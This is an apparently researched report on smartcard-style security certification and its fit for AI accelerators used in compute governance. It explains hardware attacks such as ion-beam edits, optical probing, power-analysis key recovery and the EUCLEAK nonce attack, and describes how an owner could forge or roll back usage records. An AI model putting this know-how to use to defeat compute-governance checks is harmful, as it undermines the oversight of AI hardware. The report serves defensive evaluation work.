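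| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotals | 13 + 10 | 13 + 11 | 19 + 13 |
| **Total** | **23** | **24** | **32** |

Today a score of 23 points is rated Enhanced-Basic, which matches AVA_VAN.3 and is 8 points short of High. Schröder said an active shield and more complex wire routing could raise the score. A shield could add all 8 points: 4 if both attackers needed a high-end ion beam, 2 if the second attacker had to be an expert to operate it, and 2 if the first attack took more than a month.

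Tarnovsky's attack could fall in any of three rating bands. The low estimate assumes fewer than ten chips and an inexpensive ion beam, which ENISA counts as specialized equipment. The high estimate assumes more than 100 chips and a high-end ion beam, which counts as bespoke, and uses the row for attacks that take more than four months. That row is meant for extrapolated times, so a laboratory might refuse to apply it even though the work took six months or more. If an experienced laboratory could do the work in under a month, the low estimate would fall to 22.

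We therefore can't tell from the public record whether the SLE 66 deserved its certificate. If the attack rated 32 points, the chip would meet the requirement despite losing its secrets, because the certificate means only that an attack will be difficult, but it would fail if the attack rated 24. sec-certs' *Infineon Smart Card IC (Security Controller) SLE66CLX800PE*, an entry in a database of certificates, lists the original certificate as valid until September 2019, more than nine years after the talk. BSI had warned that its certificate reflected the attacks known at the time, and recommended regular reassessment.

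Both estimates give Tarnovsky no points for knowledge because he apparently worked without inside information, which seems to be normal. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) writes that almost no actual attacks on smartcards used inside information, and that most began with a card bought at retail. A developer can earn several points in an evaluation by guarding its documents closely, but this secrecy provides little protection if attackers don't need the documents.

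### Meshes, sensors and the unprotected back

According to Anderson, STMicroelectronics introduced the mesh in 1995. The mesh is a thin sensor wire that zigzags across the chip's top metal layer. If the chip finds the wire broken or shorted at power-up, it overwrites its keys. The mesh can only react when the chip has power, so an attacker can edit the wiring while the chip is off and then switch it on. A focused ion beam can make these edits with a precision of tens of nanometres, and Anderson says the equipment rents for about $100 an hour. Later designs use several sensor wires carrying real signals, which the attacker has to repair after cutting. Some chips also have hard coatings that slow the ion beam.

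Other defences make the target harder to find or read. Early chips had separate blocks that anyone with a microscope could recognise, but design software now scatters the logic so that the gates look randomly placed. Light sensors can detect an opened package. An internal clock stops an attacker from slowing the chip down to read it.

Optical probing uses light instead of needles. When a laser hits a transistor that is switched off, the chip draws slightly more current, so an attacker who scans the laser across a memory can map which transistors are on. Attackers first did this from the front of the chip, but by about 2007 smartcard chips typically had seven metal layers, which blocked the light. Researchers then turned to the back, since silicon is transparent to some infrared light and a conventional chip has no wiring there. Transistors also emit faint light when they switch, which a sensitive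 detector can pick up through the silicon.

A mesh on the front does not protect against any of this. According to iTnews' *Ion beam used to wiretap secure chips*, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and the security company IOActive thinned the back of a low-security Atmel chip in 2013, located its encryption circuits with an infrared camera, and then used an ion beam to reach them. They thought the method would also work on highly secure chips, but they demonstrated it on an easier target.

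Attack methods have improved faster than experts expected. In 2008 two researchers read encryption keys from the light emissions of an outdated chip with 800-nanometre features, but doubted that the method would work below 120 nanometres. By the following year Sergei Skorobogatov, a colleague of Anderson's at Cambridge, had read a key from a 130-nanometre chip with a detector sold to amateur astronomers. Anderson had advised on that chip's defences. Certified chips stay in use for years, so improved attacks can defeat them long before anyone replaces them.

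### Smaller transistors on a much larger die

In *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, Tarnovsky (2010) describes the security chips of the time as having features below 220 nanometres and four or more metal layers. Smartcard chips have shrunk slowly since then. Most used a 90-nanometre process in 2019, according to Anderson, and a security controller that Infineon launched in March 2026 uses a 28-nanometre process (EEJournal's *Infineon launches TEGRION™ SLI22 automotive security controller with post-quantum cryptography* (2026)). Nvidia's B300 uses a 4-nanometre-class process. These process names no longer correspond to any single dimension on the chip, but the B300 is still denser than these security chips.

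Published attacks have partly achieved this kind of probing. In *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe*, a talk on 25 years of smartcard attacks, Janke and Laackmann showed needles directly contacting signals on chips below 65 nanometres, typically five needles at a time. In 2017 Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues, in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, read the decrypted contents of a 28-nanometre programmable chip from the back. Their optical resolution was only about one micrometre, yet they needed fewer than ten working days and no thinning of the silicon. A year later the same group, in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, extracted a 256-bit key from a 20-nanometre chip while its main power was off, so its other defences could not react.

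The B300 would be much harder to probe because its transistors are packed so densely. It has 208 billion transistors on about 1,600 square millimetres, so a spot one micrometre across covers roughly 100 of them. A lens placed directly on the silicon can shrink the spot to around a quarter of a micrometre, which would still cover about six. An attacker may not need to separate them if only one transistor in the spot changes with the secret. The 28-nanometre result shows that a coarse spot can be good enough, but it doesn't show that the same method would work on an accelerator.

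Chip makers have to find faults in their own products, which creates a market for tools that work on the newest processes. Anderson reported in 2020 that the makers of such tools were aiming to support 9-nanometre chips. The best tools cost millions, a serious obstacle for a criminal but less of one for a large AI company or a state. The smartcard table barely reflects this cost, since it gives a €5 million tool the same points as a €250,000 one.

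Small transistors make the evaluator's work harder too. A laboratory that specialises in smartcards may not own tools for a 4-nanometre chip, and the obvious lender is the chip maker whose product it is evaluating. If the laboratory fails to read a signal, it also has to decide whether the chip resists probing or its own microscope isn't good enough.

The large area mostly helps the defender. Anderson reports that Chinese reverse-engineering firms charge 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, the B300 would have about 50 billion gates, and copying them all at that price would cost $15 billion. An attacker would need only the security block, which would cost $300,000 if it had a million gates, though the rate would surely be higher on a 4-nanometre chip. The attacker could look for the block by watching where the chip emits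 light during cryptography. Hiding the block can still delay attackers. Sony put authentication logic in the PlayStation 2's graphics chip in 2000, and makers of unlicensed accessories took several years and millions of dollars to catch up. An evaluation laboratory gets the design documents, so it has less trouble finding the block.

The attack also depends on the type of memory. In 2016 Skorobogatov and two colleagues used an electron microscope to read data from flash memory through the back of a chip. The most advanced logic processes don't offer flash, so an accelerator would more likely keep permanent keys in tiny fuses. Anderson notes that an attacker can strip a chip and read its fuses under a microscope, though this destroys the chip. He considers this of limited interest when every device has its own key, but an accelerator's owner could still use the extracted key to sign false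 usage reports, as long as nobody noticed that the real chip was gone.

### Access from the back, and power wiring that blocks it

The accelerator's clearest disadvantage is its face-down die, which exposes its back once the cooling plate and any lid are off. A smartcard-style mesh would sit on the underside, between the die and the rest of the package, which an attacker can hardly reach without detaching the die and breaking its connections. The extra metal layers are also on that side, so they protect against needles from the front but not against light from the back. A mesh over the whole die would also take space from the wires that carry well over a thousand amperes, so covering only a small security block would be easier.

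Exposing the back of the chip helps the evaluator as much as the attacker. Both have to keep the chip cool while they work, but cooling is less of a problem if the secret appears during start-up, when the large arithmetic units are still idle.

An optical attack through bare silicon no longer works on chips made with the newest manufacturing processes. Intel's 18A process puts the power wiring on the back of the wafer and keeps the signal wiring on the front, so the transistors lie between two stacks of metal. TSMC has announced a process called A16 that does the same. The B300 and Rubin still use the older arrangement.

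The change may help a different attacker, one who works from the upper side of the chip. In Intel's version the power wiring faces the package, so the signal wiring is on the upper side, under a supporting piece of silicon. An attacker who removed that silicon would reach the signal wires first, much as Tarnovsky did on his smartcard chip, and could try to edit or probe them with the die still in its package. The designer could then put a mesh in the top signal layer, where it would again face the attacker. No published attack has tested either idea on an accelerator.

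Back-side power also blocks the view that chip makers use to find faults in their own chips. Intel developed new debugging methods for a test chip with this wiring in 2023. Manufacturers can compensate by building more test circuits into the chip, but smartcard attackers have long targeted test circuits and have repaired blown fuses to switch them back on. An evaluation laboratory would need those circuits to examine the chip at all, and would then have to establish that the owner of a finished accelerator cannot use them.

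## How reliable the ratings are: a missed flaw and a ten-laboratory exercise

Infineon's SLE 78 chips encrypt the entire bus, so needles like Tarnovsky's cannot pick up readable data. But in *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) of NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips, extracted signing keys from these chips without opening the chip package. The weakness was in Infineon's cryptographic library, the software that handles encryption and signatures on the chip, and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations had missed it. A laboratory can only score the attacks it finds, so a missed attack always makes a product look stronger than it is.

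### Guessing a key one piece at a time

Many chips draw slightly more power when the data they handle contains more ones. Suppose a chip combines each input with a secret four-bit key by flipping the input's bits wherever the key has a one. An attacker who knows the inputs can measure the power drawn for each input, then predict how many ones the result would contain under every possible key. The numbers below are invented.

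| Input | Measured power | Ones predicted if the key is 1010 | Ones predicted if the key is 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0110 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1011 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 |
| **Correlation with the measurements** | | **0.99** | **−0.15** |

The last row shows how closely the predictions *p* rise and fall with the measurements *m*, on a scale from −1 to 1:

ρ = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √(Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²)

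Here *p̄* and *m̄* are the averages. The key 1010 fits almost perfectly and 0011 doesn't fit at all. On a real chip, activity in other circuits hides these small differences, so the attacker needs many more recordings. In *Implementation Attacks on High-Security Devices*, a lecture on how laboratories test secure chips, Herbst says an evaluation may call for more than five million recordings.

The method is powerful because it splits the key into pieces. A 128-bit key for AES, the standard encryption algorithm, has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker compares 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses with the recordings instead of trying 2¹²⁸ keys. The usual defence is masking, in which the chip mixes its data with a fresh random number each time so that the attacker can't predict the intermediate values. Designers also add dummy operations and shuffle the order of the real ones.

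### Twenty-six points for an AES key

In *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?* (2015), Thiebeauld, then chief executive of the security company eShard, scores a hypothetical attack of this type. The attacker extracts a complete AES key from a secure element, a smartcard-type chip.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | under a month: 3 | under a day: 3 |
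| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | critical: 6 | public: 0 |
| Samples | fewer than 10: 0 | fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | specialized: 3 | specialized: 4 |
| **Subtotal** | **17** | **9** |

The total of 26 is 5 points short of High, so the chip fails at AVA_VAN.5. Six of the 26 points come from the secrecy of the design information that the first attacker needed. If the developer had published that information, the same attack would score 20 and the rating would fall two bands, from Moderate to Basic, even though the chip would leak just as much.

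Other entries depend partly on the laboratory. A laboratory that needed five weeks instead of four would add 2 points for time. If it also used an oscilloscope costing more than €200,000 in both phases, it would add 4 for equipment, and the chip would pass with 32. Ratings are supposed to reflect the easiest route, so the certification body should object if a cheaper oscilloscope would do, but it can object only if it knows that.

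A single point can decide the result. An example in Herbst's lecture gives 9 points for identification and 21 for exploitation, for a total of 30. But the six identification entries add up to 10, so the total should be 31, which is the lowest passing score at AVA_VAN.5.

Besides repairing a product that fails, a developer can, according to Herbst, discuss the result with the laboratory, claim less security, or change the user guidance to make an optional protection compulsory. In the last case, the certificate holds only for customers who follow the guidance.

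### The division that gave away the key

The YubiKey 5, a small USB device for logging in to websites, contains an SLE 78. To prove its identity, it signs a challenge from the website with ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. For each signature, the chip draws a new secret random number *k*, called a nonce, and uses it to compute a public value *r*. It then calculates the rest of the signature:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

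Here *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message, and *N* is a public constant. An attacker who learns *k* for just one signature can solve for the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

The correlation method needs many recordings of the same secret, so it doesn't work on *k*, which changes with every signature. Roche had to recover *k* from a recording of a single signature.

He found his opening in the calculation of *k*⁻¹. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which finds an inverse by repeated division with remainder. For the numbers 101 and 13, the divisions go as follows:

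- 101 = **7** × 13 + 10
- 13 = **1** × 10 + 3
- 10 = **3** × 3 + 1
- 3 = **3** × 1 + 0

Starting from 34 instead of 13 takes only three divisions, with quotients 2, 1 and 33. The quotients for 13 are 7, 1, 3 and 3, and an attacker who sees them and knows 101 can work out 13, because 7 + 1/(1 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) = 101/13.

In Infineon's code, how long each division took depended on the numbers involved. The chip's electromagnetic signal showed where each division began and how long its parts took, which revealed the approximate size of each quotient and some details of how the chip calculated it. A computer could then search for a starting number that matched all these clues. For the YubiKey, the search took fewer than 2²⁸ (about 270 million) attempts and finished within minutes.

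Infineon had masked the nonce by multiplying it by a random number before the inversion, so the search produced only the masked value. But the mask was just 32 bits long, so a computer can find it among the roughly four billion possibilities in seconds. A mask as long as the nonce would have prevented this.

### Two years of work, five minutes of measurement

Roche worked out most of this on a different product, a Feitian smartcard that contained a similar SLE 78. The card was cheap and easy to buy, and he could load it with keys he chose. He could also run signature verification, which applies the same inversion to a public number, and Infineon had not masked the inversion there. ENISA's rule on sibling products is meant for this situation.

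The project took two years, with long pauses. Roche gave it up in the summer of 2023 and returned to it in early 2024. The attack on the YubiKey was much quicker. He recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes and picked out six that were easy to analyse, five of which yielded the key. Matching the signals by hand took almost 24 hours, but he thought software could reduce the whole analysis to less than an hour. A thief would also have to open the plastic case and, to avoid suspicion, close it again convincingly, which Roche did not try.

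His basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

The two estimates below apply the current smartcard table to his attack. Both are illustrations.

| Points (identification + exploitation) | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 3 | 6 + 4 |
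| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 7 + 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotals | 11 + 7 | 16 + 12 |
| **Total** | **18** | **28** |

The high estimate assumes that the first attack needed experts in both measurement and mathematics, that the second attacker was also an expert, and that the expensive oscilloscope was necessary. Even so, the attack falls 3 points short of High. Tarnovsky's attack on the older SLE 66 could be rated above or below the pass mark, but EUCLEAK's rating is a clear fail at AVA_VAN.5.

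An attempt by NCC Group, a security consultancy, to repeat the attack suggests that the low figures for exploitation may be too low for anyone who has only Roche's paper. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) reports that he had two weeks and built a probe by hand because a commercial one would not have arrived in time. He captured the signal and saw the telltale inversions, but ran out of time before recovering a key. If the second attacker needed up to a month, the high estimate would rise to 30, still one point too low. Under the rating method, however, the second attacker gets a complete script, including the software that Kondziela lacked.

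### Fourteen years and about 80 certificates

Roche used the public certification documents to trace the library through four generations of Infineon chips. He counted about 80 certifications between 2010 and 2024, plus just under 30 updates to existing certificates. The TPMs were certified at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5. He carried out the full attack on only two products, both from the oldest generation. On a newer chip he confirmed the same timing differences, and on a TPM he saw the same pattern of divisions. He inferred from these four products that every version of the library was vulnerable, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied.

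There were fewer chances to find the flaw than there were certificates. TÜV Informationstechnik, which had also evaluated the SLE 66, carried out all of these evaluations, including those for two chips certified by the Dutch certification body instead of Germany's BSI. Many of the certificates were also renewals covering much the same code. If the laboratory judged the inversion safe in 2010, it had little reason to re-examine it at each renewal.

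Laboratories don't publish their full evaluation reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory overlooked the timing or noticed it and relied on the mask. Evaluators would have found some reassurance in the research literature. Roche quotes a 2020 paper reporting that a widely used software library had adopted the extended Euclidean algorithm as a hardened inversion method, and that nobody had published a side-channel attack on it. As far as he knows, his attack was the first.

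That only partly excuses the laboratory. Exploiting the leak took new mathematics, but Roche needed none to notice in his early recordings that the running time varied, which surprised him for such a sensitive operation. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* describes an earlier case in which academics recovered signing keys from some of the company's TPMs by timing thousands of signatures. After EUCLEAK, STMicroelectronics stated that its certified products use a different algorithm that calculates the inverse in constant time. A laboratory with Infineon's source code could have asked for a constant-time calculation too.

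NinjaLab had made a similar discovery before EUCLEAK. In 2021 it extracted an ECDSA key from a chip in Google's Titan security key, which belonged to an older family made by NXP. The attack required about ten hours with the device.

### How the companies and BSI responded

Roche informed Infineon, the affected device makers and the German and French authorities on 19 April 2024. By 26 July, Infineon had a working repair that made the mask the same length as the nonce. Infineon offered him a repaired TPM to test, but he declined because he could not check the change properly without the source code. He preferred to leave the check to the evaluation laboratory, which would have the code. In a March 2025 talk, also titled *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) noted that Infineon still had not made a public statement.

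BSI issued a new certificate for some SLE 78 chips on 3 July 2024, while the flaw was still confidential. The certificate excluded all the cryptographic libraries. The hardware kept its rating because the vulnerable software was no longer part of the target of evaluation.

After publication, BSI investigated German identity cards and passports and found them safe. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, this is because they do not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library. Large card manufacturers often write their own libraries. BSI later issued three certificates for TPMs with repaired software and told heise online that it was still analyzing other products (*EUCLEAK*).

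In 2025, BSI also recertified one of the affected chip families at AVA_VAN.5, with a certificate valid until August 2030 (BSI, 2025). Buyers need to check which library version a certificate covers. Roche lists repaired versions for the three newer generations but none for the SLE 78.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and began shipping the new version in May 2024. Owners cannot update older keys. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw's severity as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, and rules out a general replacement programme. Another manufacturer, Swissbit, gave the flaw in its affected security keys the same score in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024).

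Yubico argues that customers can largely avoid the danger by keeping hold of their keys and promptly cancelling any they lose. This is sensible advice against thieves, and Roche agrees that a vulnerable key is still safer than none. It would not protect a governance feature, because the attacker would be the accelerator's owner, who never has to give the device back. Yubico also warns in its advisory that an attacker could extract the key that identifies a device as a genuine YubiKey and use it in a fraudulent one. If an accelerator signed its usage reports with such a key, its owner might be able to forge them after one successful recording, provided the signal could be picked out on so large a chip.

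### Ten laboratories and one storage device

In 2019 the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI had ten laboratories attack the same product. These were all the laboratories licensed for CSPN, a French certification scheme separate from Common Criteria. ANSSI was considering a new CSPN category for devices whose security depends on both hardware and software, and it wanted to see whether the laboratories could evaluate them. ANSSI and the laboratories describe the results in *Inter-CESTI*.

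The target, WooKey, is an encrypting USB storage device that ANSSI developed as an open-source project. To unlock it, the user inserts a smartcard and enters two PINs on a touch screen. Each laboratory received an unlocked device and a locked one, with smartcards for both, and could read the entire design.

ANSSI assigned the attacks to the laboratories, deliberately giving most of the hardware tests to software specialists and more of the software tests to hardware specialists. It excluded lasers, focused ion beams and chemical removal of the package as too demanding for CSPN. The exercise therefore covered much less demanding attacks than an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation would. The published account describes 15 attack paths without linking them to particular laboratories, and the table lists eight of them.

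| Test | Result | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Random input to the software that reads the smartcard | no flaw found, with 70% of the code reached | not given |
| Voltage glitch against the same software | control of the program, shown on a development board | about €230 of equipment, one success an hour |
| Random requests to the operating system's core | complete control from an ordinary program | not given |
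| Check of memory separation between programs | no flaw found | 4 person-days |
| Guessing the first PIN automatically | four-digit PIN found | 15 hours for the guessing |
| Review of the programs on the smartcards | weak points, but no direct attack | about 20 person-days |
| Side-channel analysis of ECDSA signatures | probable weakness, not tested in practice | time ran out |
| Side-channel attack on an integrity check | secret data recovered on a special test board | 19 days |

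The first two rows concern the same software. They show that a clean test result rules out only the method the laboratory tried, on the version it tried. Fuzzing, which means feeding the software millions of odd messages, found nothing. But a brief voltage disturbance could make the software misread the length of a message and overwrite its own memory. WooKey's designers had included a protection against this, but a misspelled setting left it out of the finished program, so anyone who relied on the documentation would have believed it was there.

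The attack on the integrity check used the correlation method one byte at a time, with 256 guesses per byte, and needed about 1,000 averaged recordings. The evaluators used a high-end oscilloscope because the laboratory had one, but did not need most of its capabilities. If they had scored the attack by the equipment they used, they would have overrated its difficulty. They did not carry out the complete attack on a real WooKey, but expected it to work.

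In the ECDSA analysis, the evaluators concentrated on the main multiplication in the signature, where most published attacks aim, and found a probable weakness. They also considered the inversion of the nonce, the step EUCLEAK attacked in Infineon's library, and reported no weakness there. WooKey uses a different library, so they may well have been right. Roche had also started with the multiplication, and turned to the inversion only after making no progress. Evaluators with a few weeks will naturally begin where earlier attacks succeeded.

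WooKey's smartcards ran on a platform with a Common Criteria certificate, so the laboratories assumed that the platform's built-in cryptography would resist side-channel and fault attacks, and examined only the programs running on it. Manufacturers that built products on Infineon's library relied on its certificates in the same way. Evaluators could hardly finish an evaluation without reusing earlier results, but any mistake in the lower layer then carries over into every product built on it.

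The exercise was not designed to measure how closely laboratories agree on a score. ANSSI gave them mostly different tasks outside their specialities and did not use the smartcard method. A direct test would have several laboratories separately score the same attack on the same chip, then find their own attacks on a second chip.

### Shared lists of attacks

The smartcard industry tries to reduce differences between laboratories by telling them what to look for. JHAS maintains its restricted descriptions of attacks and examples of ratings. BSI adds minimum requirements for side-channel tests of particular algorithms, and Herbst says this guidance should ensure a certain quality whichever laboratory does the work. The laboratory also agrees its test plan with the certification body before it begins and has to justify its choice of settings. Certification bodies check the laboratories themselves,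 and ANSSI holds a challenge like the WooKey exercise every year.

These measures should work well for known attacks. A laboratory that has never thought of an attack can find it in the catalogue, and one that rates it too generously can compare its score with the examples. But a catalogue can't contain an attack that nobody has published or reported. If every laboratory works from the same list, they may all overlook the same attack, and their close agreement will look like evidence that the product is secure. Any laboratory can now look for Roche's attack, but before 2024 a second laboratory following the same guidance might have missed it too.

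There is still a good case for the scheme. Thiebeauld points out that a certificate is valid only on the day of issue and only for a defined scope, but he credits evaluations with dramatically improving the security of payment cards and passports. Evaluations have also given experts across the industry almost a common language for comparing attacks. When EUCLEAK appeared, the public certificates helped Roche identify the affected chips, and Infineon had a fix in just over three months. An uncertified chip might have had many simpler flaws and no such records.

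This defence is stronger for the scheme as a whole than for any one certificate. The improvement Thiebeauld describes took years of attacks on cards that criminals wanted to break, with a committee of experts recording what worked. In 2015 he found no such committee active outside secure chips and payment terminals. An AI accelerator evaluated for the first time would have unfamiliar circuits and a much shorter list of known attacks, so a high score would be weaker evidence of tamper resistance than the same score on a smartcard. Having two laboratories attack it independently would be expensive, but the rating would then not depend on one team's judgment.

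## A smartcard-grade security block inside a phone processor

An evaluation laboratory would find most of an AI accelerator unfamiliar, but might not have to certify the whole chip. Phone makers faced a similar problem when they began moving the functions of SIM cards and payment chips into the phone's main processor, which is far too large to evaluate like a smartcard. Some chip makers now put these functions in a small security block inside the processor and have only that block certified.

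For years such blocks had no protection profile of their own, a gap that Eurosmart (2023) calls a major barrier to their adoption. A group of developers, laboratories and certification bodies wrote one, and BSI registered it as BSI-CC-PP-0117. The current version, Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023), requires AVA_VAN.5, the same level required for a bank card chip.

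### Where the boundary runs

Under the profile, the block has its own processor, memory and random number generator, and its own circuits for monitoring power, clock and reset signals. Its developer fixes the position of every transistor and wire, and the maker of the larger chip inserts the finished layout unchanged. The rest of the chip supplies power and a reset signal, often a clock, and a connection to the outside world. The block includes the circuits that control these connections. Normally its security may not depend on anything else in the chip. If it does, the security target has to describe the dependency and, where needed, add requirements for it.

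Qualcomm's Secure Processing Unit, part of its Snapdragon phone processors, follows this pattern. The security target for the SPU300, certified in January 2026, describes a "black box" that treats the rest of the phone processor as external (Qualcomm, 2026). Other parts of the chip send it requests much as a card terminal sends requests to a smartcard. Inside, a separate cryptographic unit holds keys that the block's own main processor can use but cannot read. The block also has the usual sensors against fault injection.

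Because the block treats everything around it as untrusted, the laboratory can ignore the phone's operating system and the billions of other transistors on the chip. But the block shares its silicon with those transistors, and the profile lists how an attacker might benefit. Light reaches the block through the same silicon. Someone who controls the chip's power management could push the block outside its safe limits. The neighbouring circuits add noise to any power measurement, which can make a side-channel attack harder but, according to the profile, doesn't prevent it.

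The SPU300 is certified against an older profile, BSI-CC-PP-0084, which BSI registered in 2014 for stand-alone security chips. Qualcomm argues that this profile applies because the block needs only power, memory and a connection from the rest of the chip. The choice makes little difference to the level of protection, since the newer profile includes the older one's requirements.

### Old copies of valid data

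A security block is too small to store all its software and data, so it uses the phone's ordinary memory chips. The profile allows this external memory to be either "secure", with its own protections and included in the target of evaluation, or "passive", with no protections and outside the target. If the memory is passive, the block must protect everything before sending it there. Qualcomm's block uses passive memory. It encrypts its data, adds a code that reveals any change, and checks both when the data comes back.

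One attack remains, and it would be useful to the owner of a metered accelerator. Suppose the block has saved an encrypted record showing that the chip has used 100 hours of its allowance. The owner copies the record, runs the chip for another 900 hours and writes the old copy back. The copy is genuine, so the block decrypts and accepts it, and the chip's recorded use is 100 hours instead of 1,000.

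To prevent this, the block has to store something that changes with every update. One method is a hash tree, in which the block computes a short fingerprint of each piece of data, then fingerprints of groups of fingerprints, until only one remains. If it keeps that last fingerprint where the attacker can't alter it, an old copy of any piece will no longer match. An earlier Qualcomm block, the SPU230, uses a hash tree for the data it keeps in the phone's permanent storage, according to BSI (2023). The SPU300 has an always-on section that detects old copies, and a monitor that reports when the battery fails.

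An accelerator's security block could protect its usage records and licences in the same way. It would not protect the 288 gigabytes of working data in a B300's memory stacks, because that data never passes through the block.

### What the laboratories tested

Three certification reports on Qualcomm's blocks show how the evaluations have developed: BSI's report on the SPU230 and two by Mujal for the Dutch certification body TrustCB, *Certification Report Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU280* (2024) and *Certification Report Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU300* (2026).

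| | SPU230 | SPU280 | SPU300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | Snapdragon 855 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 |
| First certified | 2019 | November 2023 | January 2026 |
| Current level | EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 | EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5 | EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5 |
| Test effort | not given | 29 weeks | 40.4 weeks |
| Side-channel attacks | not given | 40% | 54% |
| Fault injection | not given | 24% | 45% |
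| Physical attacks | not given | 7% | not listed |
| Measuring the chip's behaviour | not given | 29% | not listed |
| Package part of the target | yes | no | not listed as a component |

The SPU280 percentages are shares of all testing, while the SPU300 percentages are shares of the attack testing only. In all three evaluations, the laboratory found no attack that scored below the pass mark.

The SPU300's 40.4 weeks of work are about nine months, three times ENISA's guide figure for a new smartcard chip. The Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 is made on a 3-nanometre-class process, which packs transistors more densely than the B300's process does. Laboratories can therefore complete an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation on modern silicon, at least for a small block.

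They spent very little of that time on physical attacks such as probing. For the SPU280, these took 7% of 29 weeks, or about two weeks. For the SPU300, side-channel attacks and fault injection took up 99% of the attack testing, which left less than half a week for everything else. The laboratory may have dismissed most invasive attacks on paper, since the expertise and equipment needed for work with a high-end ion beam score many points on their own. That is sensible for a phone, but an accelerator's owner might well pay for the ion beam, and half a week of testing would give little evidence of whether such an attack would succeed.

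The laboratory carried out part of its attack testing of the SPU230 in Qualcomm's own facilities for testing and fault-finding, and it also used open samples in debug mode. According to atsec's *Congratulating Qualcomm on CC certification of their Snapdragon 855 SOC*, two laboratories shared the evaluation, with atsec evaluating the software and T-Systems the hardware.

Later evaluations stopped including the package in the target. The SPU230's certificate covers the processor and the memory package stacked on it. The SPU280's certificate explicitly excludes the package. For the SPU300, Qualcomm describes the package but doesn't list it among the target's hardware components. The newer profile lets the developer choose whether to include the package. A developer who wants credit for the shielding must specify how to assemble the package, and the laboratory then assesses that specification.

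A certification that excludes the package would be the better model for an accelerator. A block certified that way should reach High without any points for packaging, and an accelerator's exposed die might not earn those points.

Buyers would also need to check what the evaluation excludes. It doesn't cover the SPU300's functions for making digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Mujal warns that some key sizes the SPU300 supports are too short for AVA_VAN.5.

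### Building on a certified block

A security block is of little use until someone adds software to it, such as a payment application. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory evaluates the combination without repeating the attacks on the hardware. The base product's full evaluation report is confidential, so the laboratory works from a shorter document derived from it, the "ETR for composite evaluation", which sets out what it must take into account. The laboratory then checks that the new software follows the base product's security guidance, and tests the two together.

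The SPU300's evaluation produced such a document. The SPU230's recertification did not, but BSI noted that the laboratory could supply one later. BSI also tells anyone reusing a certificate to look for newer results on the base product, and recommends reassessing that product regularly, for example every year. Flaws can be found after certification, as happened with Infineon's library.

Composite evaluation would suit governance features well. The accelerator's security block would be the base, with the metering or licensing software on top. If a government changed its licensing rules, the laboratory would have to re-examine only the software. The method helps much less with the rest of the chip, because it extends the evaluation to layers on top of the block but not to the circuits beside it.

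A manufacturer also could not simply copy a certified block into its next accelerator, because the profile allows reuse in a different chip only if the connections stay the same and the same factories make the block on the same process. Nvidia moved from a 4-nanometre-class process for the B300 to a 3-nanometre-class one for Rubin about a year later. At that pace, the block would need a new layout and a lot of new testing for each generation.

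### Security processors in accelerators

Accelerators already contain security processors. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has keys built in at manufacture, checks its firmware's signatures when it starts, and can send signed reports about its configuration (Ansari, 2026, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's GPUs reportedly each contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. AMD also builds a dedicated security processor into its accelerators.

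Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its identity and checks the first software it runs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 as a block for server processors and accelerators. It takes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware at start-up and signs the list, so that a remote user can check what the chip is running. Version 2 adds signatures that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Google started OpenTitan in 2019 with lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge. OpenTitan began as a separate security chip and includes defences against side-channel attacks and fault injection. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip maker, began manufacturing it in 2025.

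Ansari notes that proposals for governance features recommend both designs because a regulator or a foreign government could check them for back doors. But a company that supports Caliptra may not have included it in its current accelerators, and using either design doesn't automatically make a chip certified. Caliptra is published as source code, and each chip maker turns that code into its own physical layout. A certificate under the profile covers one fixed layout, so AMD's and Nvidia's versions would need separate evaluations even if their code were identical.

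The smartcard table also puts open designs at a disadvantage because it gives points for secret design information (6 of the 26 in Thiebeauld's example). That seems backwards for a governance feature, where openness is part of the reason for trusting the chip. A manufacturer could publish the code and still earn some of those points by keeping the physical layout confidential.

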